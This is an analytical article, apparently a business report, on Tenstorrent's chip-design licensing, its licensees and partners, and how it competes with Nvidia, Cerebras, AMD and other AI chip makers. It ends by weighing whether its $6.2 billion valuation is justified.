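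Ascalon also follows RVA23, a standard list of features for RISC-V processors. Software built for RVA23 should run on any processor that supports the whole list, so a licensee doesn't need special versions of its programs. The standard is important because anyone can add to the RISC-V instruction set, and incompatible versions would be a serious problem for software developers.

In July 2026 Tenstorrent added Ascalon S, a smaller version of its Ascalon X core. It takes up about half the area and delivers about 140% of the performance per square millimetre. Each Ascalon S is therefore about 70% as fast, but two fit in the space of one Ascalon X and together do about 40% more work. This suits a server that runs many separate jobs, but not a single program that has to finish quickly.

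Tenstorrent is selling Ascalon S for AI agents, which switch between running a model and running ordinary software such as web searches or database queries. Keller explained the reasoning to EE Times with Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a job is sped up, the other parts limit how fast the whole job can get. Suppose an agent's task takes nine seconds on an AI chip and one second on a CPU. If the AI chip becomes ten times as fast, the whole task takes 1.9 seconds, and the CPU accounts for more than half of it. Faster AI chips therefore increase demand for better CPUs, and Tenstorrent wants to sell both.

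Customers can also license Tensix cores for their own AI chips. Keller said the design can scale from one core to 1,000, and one of the largest cloud companies was considering it for a small chip. Such companies design big AI chips for their data centres, but he argued they can't simply cut those down to fit a camera or a phone.

Tenstorrent's Innovation License lets a customer own and modify its copy of a design. Under a more typical licence, a chip maker can use a processor core but can't modify it, and depends on the licensor for improvements. With the Innovation License, a company could add its own instructions for, say, encryption or radar, and continue developing the core even if a competitor bought Tenstorrent. The benefit of being able to continue after a takeover was probably easier to explain to customers after the takeover reports in May and June.

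Under the licence, a customer with its own engineers could develop the next version of a design without paying for another licence, so Tenstorrent needs to charge more upfront or improve its designs faster than the customer can. It hasn't published its prices or said whether these customers also pay royalties.

Tenstorrent also wants to sell Ascalon in China. Aniket Saha, its vice president of product strategy, said in December 2025 that the company was "seeing strong traction" there. It works with its partner CoreLab to support customers in the region, and says the design complies with export rules. China is an obvious market for an instruction set that no foreign company owns, but Tenstorrent is American and the US government could tighten those rules. Sales to China may also be hard to explain to governments that are considering Tenstorrent's hardware for national security.

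### LG, Samsung and Japan's 2-nanometre programme

LG has the clearest plans of Tenstorrent's licensees. According to a blog post by GPU.net, it licensed both Tensix and Ascalon, at first for smart television chips, and expanded the agreement in 2024 to cover chips across its product range. LG sells enough appliances that the royalties could eventually be substantial, but neither LG nor Tenstorrent has announced how many products use the designs.

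Tenstorrent also names Samsung as a licensee in its October announcement, but does not say which designs Samsung has licensed or how Samsung plans to use them. Samsung makes phones, televisions, memory and processors, so the agreement could be worth very little or a lot.

In Japan, Tenstorrent is working with Rapidus, a government-backed company that is trying to build a 2-nanometre foundry. Fortune reported that Rapidus aimed to begin production in 2027. LSTC, a Japanese semiconductor research group, leads a national programme to design a chip for Rapidus's process, with support from NEDO, the government's technology funding agency. Tenstorrent contributes the CPU as a chiplet, a small piece of silicon packaged together with others. It is also bringing up to 200 Japanese engineers into its design teams.

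The programme gives Tenstorrent experience with a very advanced process, and someone else pays at least part of the cost. But any income from chip sales depends on Rapidus, which has to get a factory working at a level only a few companies have reached. NEDO has since chosen Tenstorrent and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks for another project, which combines processors with optical connections, according to a November 2026 headline on Design & Reuse.

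Car makers could be another market for Tenstorrent. The company belongs to CHASSIS, a European consortium developing chiplets for vehicles. It is also combining Ascalon with AutoCore's software for driver assistance and dashboard systems. Turing, a self-driving car company in Tokyo, has run a Blackhole chip inside a vehicle. Tenstorrent describes that as a proof of concept, so royalties on each car are still a long way off.

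### What licensing brings in

Tenstorrent hasn't published figures for its licence revenue. GPU.net's post says most of Tenstorrent's bookings so far have come from licences rather than chips, but gives no source. GPU.net sells computing services and has no obvious access to Tenstorrent's accounts.

The claim is plausible for Tenstorrent's earlier years, when it had little hardware to sell. If licences made up more than half of the nearly $150 million in contracts it had signed by the end of 2024, they were worth about $75 million or more. That would be more than the $55 million list value of 500 Galaxies, but it would be spread over several years, and Tenstorrent may not have collected all of it.

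Server revenue could quickly overtake licensing revenue. If Tenstorrent delivers all 1,000 of the Galaxy servers it was building in June, they will bring in up to $110 million at list price, although much of that will go to suppliers. Royalties from Ascalon will probably be small before 2028, because the design went on sale only in December 2025 and its first licensees still have to turn it into finished chips.

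## The competition with Nvidia and other chip makers

Nvidia reported a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Tenstorrent's $1.5 billion round equals about two days of that profit. At list price, the 1,000 Galaxy servers that Tenstorrent was building in June would bring in about as much revenue as Nvidia earns in two hours.

Data centres provided $107.6 billion of the revenue, more than double the figure a year earlier. Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on research, sales and administration in the quarter, one and a half times Tenstorrent's valuation. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) noted that these were Nvidia's first results since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive. The results show no sign that the change has hurt sales.

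### What Nvidia's size buys

Nvidia reserves factory capacity years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of the company's filing. The $390 billion is about 13 times the production cost of the goods Nvidia sold that quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argued that this buying keeps rivals from getting enough capacity at TSMC and other contractors.

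One of the new agreements is with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small circuit boards inside a chip's package. Nvidia announced in November that Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by a factor of more than 3.5, with production starting in the second half of 2027.

Tenstorrent is less exposed to this than most challengers because Blackhole uses neither HBM nor the newest manufacturing processes. But SemiAnalysis estimated that memory accounted for most of an earlier jump in Nvidia's commitments, according to Tom's Hardware. The memory shortage has already tripled the price of GDDR6.

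The commitments could become a burden if demand for AI servers fell, and Huang had apparently begun to doubt the strategy before he left. Tenstorrent would lose sales too, and might have to compete with Nvidia as it sold off a large surplus of parts cheaply.

Nvidia also sells complete systems. Its latest, the Vera Rubin NVL72, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). It was already running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) points out that networking, memory, power, cooling and software increasingly determine how much useful work such a system does. Tenstorrent sells whole servers for much the same reason, but a cloud company can see Nvidia's racks working at five competitors before it orders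 one.

Customers who already own Nvidia GPUs have CUDA software and staff who know it, so it is easiest for them to order more from Nvidia. Even a company that designs its own chip can stay partly inside Nvidia's system, because Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets such chips connect to its network and use its rack designs.

Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site from which Tenstorrent drew the models for its "90%" test. If the purchase goes through, Tenstorrent's largest competitor will own the main source of the models that Tenstorrent's customers run. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to make the site harder to use with other companies' hardware.

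### Price and small orders

Keller's case for Tenstorrent against this is that it can charge less and take orders too small for larger rivals.

If a Galaxy costs $60,000 to build, as assumed earlier, Nvidia could cut its prices by more than half and still match Tenstorrent's gross margin on servers. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8%, so $100 of its sales costs it about $25 to produce. The same amount of Tenstorrent's server sales would cost about $55.

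Nvidia probably won't cut prices across its data centre business to fend off Tenstorrent. A 10% cut would cost it $10.8 billion a quarter, seven times Tenstorrent's round, and Tenstorrent's known server sales come to only about $55 million. Discounts on individual deals are a more realistic threat because they would cost Nvidia far less. For now Nvidia's prices are going up, and it expects its gross margin to slip to 71–72% next quarter.

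Competition limits Tenstorrent's opportunity to win small orders. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses outside the largest cloud providers nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the quarter. Much of that presumably went to large AI clouds, so the figure doesn't show how well Nvidia serves a business that wants four servers. Smaller buyers can also turn to AMD, which sells a GPU card, the MI350P, for ordinary servers. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) estimates the price of a server with eight of these cards at about $327,000, roughly the price of three Galaxies. The same announcement names Cirrascale, which rents out Galaxy servers, as a customer for AMD's largest system.

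Keller said buyers turned to Tenstorrent because Nvidia couldn't deliver for a year, and Cerebras has described a similar opportunity. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts in November that long waits and higher prices for GPUs had created an opening to sell hardware (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). Any company with machines ready to ship can use that opening, which may last a while because Kinsus does not expect to have all its new capacity until the third quarter of 2028.

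### The other challengers

The table gives the latest known valuation of each company. Some are old, so the dates matter.

| Company | Latest valuation | Money raised | Design | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenstorrent | $6.2 billion (October 2026) | $2.49 billion in total | Many medium-sized chips with SRAM and GDDR6 | ai&, Virtu, Equinix, Cirrascale |
| Cerebras | about $36 billion (December 2026) | $6.38 billion in its May 2026 listing | One chip the size of a silicon wafer, using SRAM | OpenAI, Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft |
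| Groq | $6.9 billion (September 2025) | $750 million in that round | Many chips that keep the model in SRAM | Nvidia as licensee, users of its cloud |
| Etched | apparently $21 billion (2026) | apparently $700 million in its latest round | A chip for transformers only | Few named publicly |
| SambaNova | over $5 billion (April 2021) | $676 million in that round | Chips with SRAM, HBM and ordinary DRAM | US national laboratories, Saudi Aramco, SoftBank |
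| d-Matrix | $2 billion (November 2025) | $450 million in total | Arithmetic circuits built into SRAM | Few named publicly |

The figures for Etched are the least certain. An article that Dina links to appears to report a $700 million Series D at a $21 billion valuation, but neither number is confirmed. If they are right, investors value Etched at more than three times as much as Tenstorrent. Etched's chip runs only transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, so its success depends on models keeping that design, whereas Keller thinks models will keep changing.

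SambaNova's 2021 valuation is the most out of date. By December 2025, Intel was reportedly discussing buying the company for about $1.6 billion, less than a third of that valuation.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion, almost three times Groq's valuation three months earlier, though Nvidia didn't announce a figure. Groq kept its cloud business and remained nominally independent, but EE Times described the arrangement as effectively an acquisition, which seems right. Eight months later, Nvidia's Groq-based racks were in full production, and Nebius was the first AI cloud to adopt them (NVIDIA).

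### What Cerebras shows

Cerebras is the best comparison because it has to publish its results. It sold 34.5 million shares at $185 each when it listed in May (Cerebras, 2026), and they closed at $311.07 on their first day. By the end of November they had fallen to about $100, 46% below the offer price. On 1 December they rose at least 19% on news of a partnership with Nvidia, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026).

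Press reports valued Cerebras at between $67 billion and about $95 billion on its first day of trading, because they counted its shares differently. The lower figure, in SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026), implies about 215 million shares. SiliconANGLE also gave a "fully diluted" value of $56.4 billion at the offer price, which implies about 305 million shares. That count is larger because it includes options and other rights to new shares. Valuations of private companies usually include these too, so the larger count gives a fairer comparison with Tenstorrent. By that count, Cerebras was worth about $36 billion after the rise on 1 December.

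Cerebras expects "core" revenue, its own adjusted measure, of $940 million to $960 million in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Its revenue in 2025 was $510 million. Cerebras still loses money, but it has $26 billion of signed business to deliver, much of it for OpenAI.

Cerebras is moving away from selling machines. Its third-quarter hardware revenue fell 29% from a year earlier, to $69 million, while revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled, to $142 million. Running the machines itself takes more capital, but its customers don't have to risk buying unfamiliar hardware, as Tenstorrent's do. Even so, the Galaxies Tenstorrent had sold by June had a list value of about $55 million, not far below Cerebras's latest quarterly hardware revenue.

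Like Tenstorrent, Cerebras has customers with a financial interest in its success. Cerebras gives large buyers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, and these reduced its reported revenue by $36 million in the third quarter, to $211 million.

Depending on one customer can also delay a listing. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, provided 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024, and Cerebras's first attempt to go public stalled when the US government reviewed G42's stake in it, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake*. Tenstorrent appears to depend much less on ai&, but several of its foreign shareholders are also customers.

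Under the December partnership, Nvidia's systems will process prompts and Cerebras's will generate the answers. Cerebras and AMD had announced a similar combination in July. Cerebras is now working with both of the GPU makers it set out to challenge, and Tenstorrent has to compete with those combinations as well as with each company alone. Keller says Galaxy servers don't need GPUs beside them. He told EE Times "maybe" about selling the two together, but he may find it harder to stay undecided.

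### Buyers that design their own chips

AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. Its new Helios rack has 72 of them, and AMD says it produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, based on AMD's own estimates of speed and rental prices. Anthropic plans to install up to 2 gigawatts of Helios systems, and OpenAI expected to bring its first online in the last quarter of 2026.

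Broadcom helps large customers design chips for their own use, including Google's TPU. OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled one such chip in June 2026. OpenAI also has deals with AMD and Cerebras, so a very large buyer that wants an alternative to Nvidia won't necessarily order from Tenstorrent.

Nvidia's margin explains why such buyers design their own chips. A company that spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia's systems pays about $7.5 billion more than they cost to make. If its own chip saved a tenth of that difference, it would have $750 million a year for a design team. A company that spends $20 million a year could save at most $15 million, which may not pay for one advanced chip design.

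The largest cloud companies account for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue. They are the biggest potential buyers of Tenstorrent's chips, but most have their own, which leaves Tenstorrent to sell to other customers. Its best chance with the largest cloud companies is to license designs for their smaller chips.

Keller told EE Times that these companies' supposed main advantage, knowing exactly which models their chips will run, may be overstated. He thinks a good balance of memory, arithmetic and networking suits any large model. The companies still spend money on Nvidia's general-purpose GPUs, which gives his view some support. But The Next Web pointed to Google's TPU as proof that a different design can win customers at scale, and Google had the money and internal demand to keep improving it for a decade.

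### How earlier challengers ended

Graphcore, a British company founded in the same year as Tenstorrent, had working chips, well-known investors and a valuation of about $2.8 billion in 2020. Its revenue was $2.7 million in 2022, and SoftBank bought it in 2024.

Intel bought Nervana in 2016 and Habana, for $2 billion, in 2019. It soon dropped Nervana's chips in favour of Habana's, which became the Gaudi line. Intel had factories, salespeople and long relationships with server makers, but it won few customers from Nvidia.

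Untether AI, which made inference chips in Toronto, closed in June 2025 when AMD hired its engineers, and it stopped supporting its chips and software. A buyer considering Tenstorrent also has to weigh the risk of losing support, although Tenstorrent's open-source software reduces that risk.

All these companies made working chips, but none sold enough of them to pay for a steady series of better ones. AMD plans a new generation of its main AI GPU every year through at least 2028, while Keller planned in 2024 to release a new Tenstorrent chip every two years. A company that falls behind has to cut its prices just when it needs money for its next design. Tenstorrent can afford to fall behind for longer than Graphcore could, because it has more cash and some income from licences, but it will need repeat orders before the cash runs out.

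### Is $6.2 billion cheap?

Tenstorrent can look cheap next to Cerebras, which is worth $36 billion, or about 38 times its expected revenue for 2026. On the same multiple, Tenstorrent would need only $163 million in annual revenue to justify its valuation. It could reach that by selling about 1,500 Galaxies at list price, or fewer with licence income. Tenstorrent's valuation is also less than a third of what Nvidia reportedly paid for Groq's technology and staff.

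Another argument for the price is that the market is enormous, but that would justify almost any chip start-up, and Graphcore's investors could have said much the same. For the price to be ten times its revenue, Tenstorrent would need $620 million a year, or 0.14% of the current annualised revenue of Nvidia's data centre business.

Tenstorrent's valuation may be high relative to its known sales. Even at Cerebras's multiple of sales, the 500 Galaxies Tenstorrent had sold by June would support a valuation of $2.1 billion if they were a full year's sales, and all 1,000 in production would support $4.2 billion. Tenstorrent has published no backlog, while Cerebras's is worth more than four times Tenstorrent's valuation.

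The Groq deal is a poor guide to the price Tenstorrent could get. Groq's technology was worth more to Nvidia than to an ordinary investor because Nvidia could put it into systems it was already selling to the world's largest buyers. Now that Nvidia has Groq's design in production and Cerebras as a partner, it has little reason to pay a similar price for another way to generate tokens quickly.

A $6.2 billion valuation is reasonable by the standards of AI chip companies in 2026 but high for Tenstorrent's known sales. If the 1,000 Galaxies are a year's output, Tenstorrent would have to sell 1.5 times as many to justify that valuation at Cerebras's multiple, and more than five times as many at ten times revenue. Investors' willingness to pay high multiples can also fade quickly. If Tenstorrent's valuation fell by the same percentage as Cerebras's shares did from their offer price to their November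 low, it would be about $3.3 billion, almost exactly where its 2025 talks with Fidelity began.
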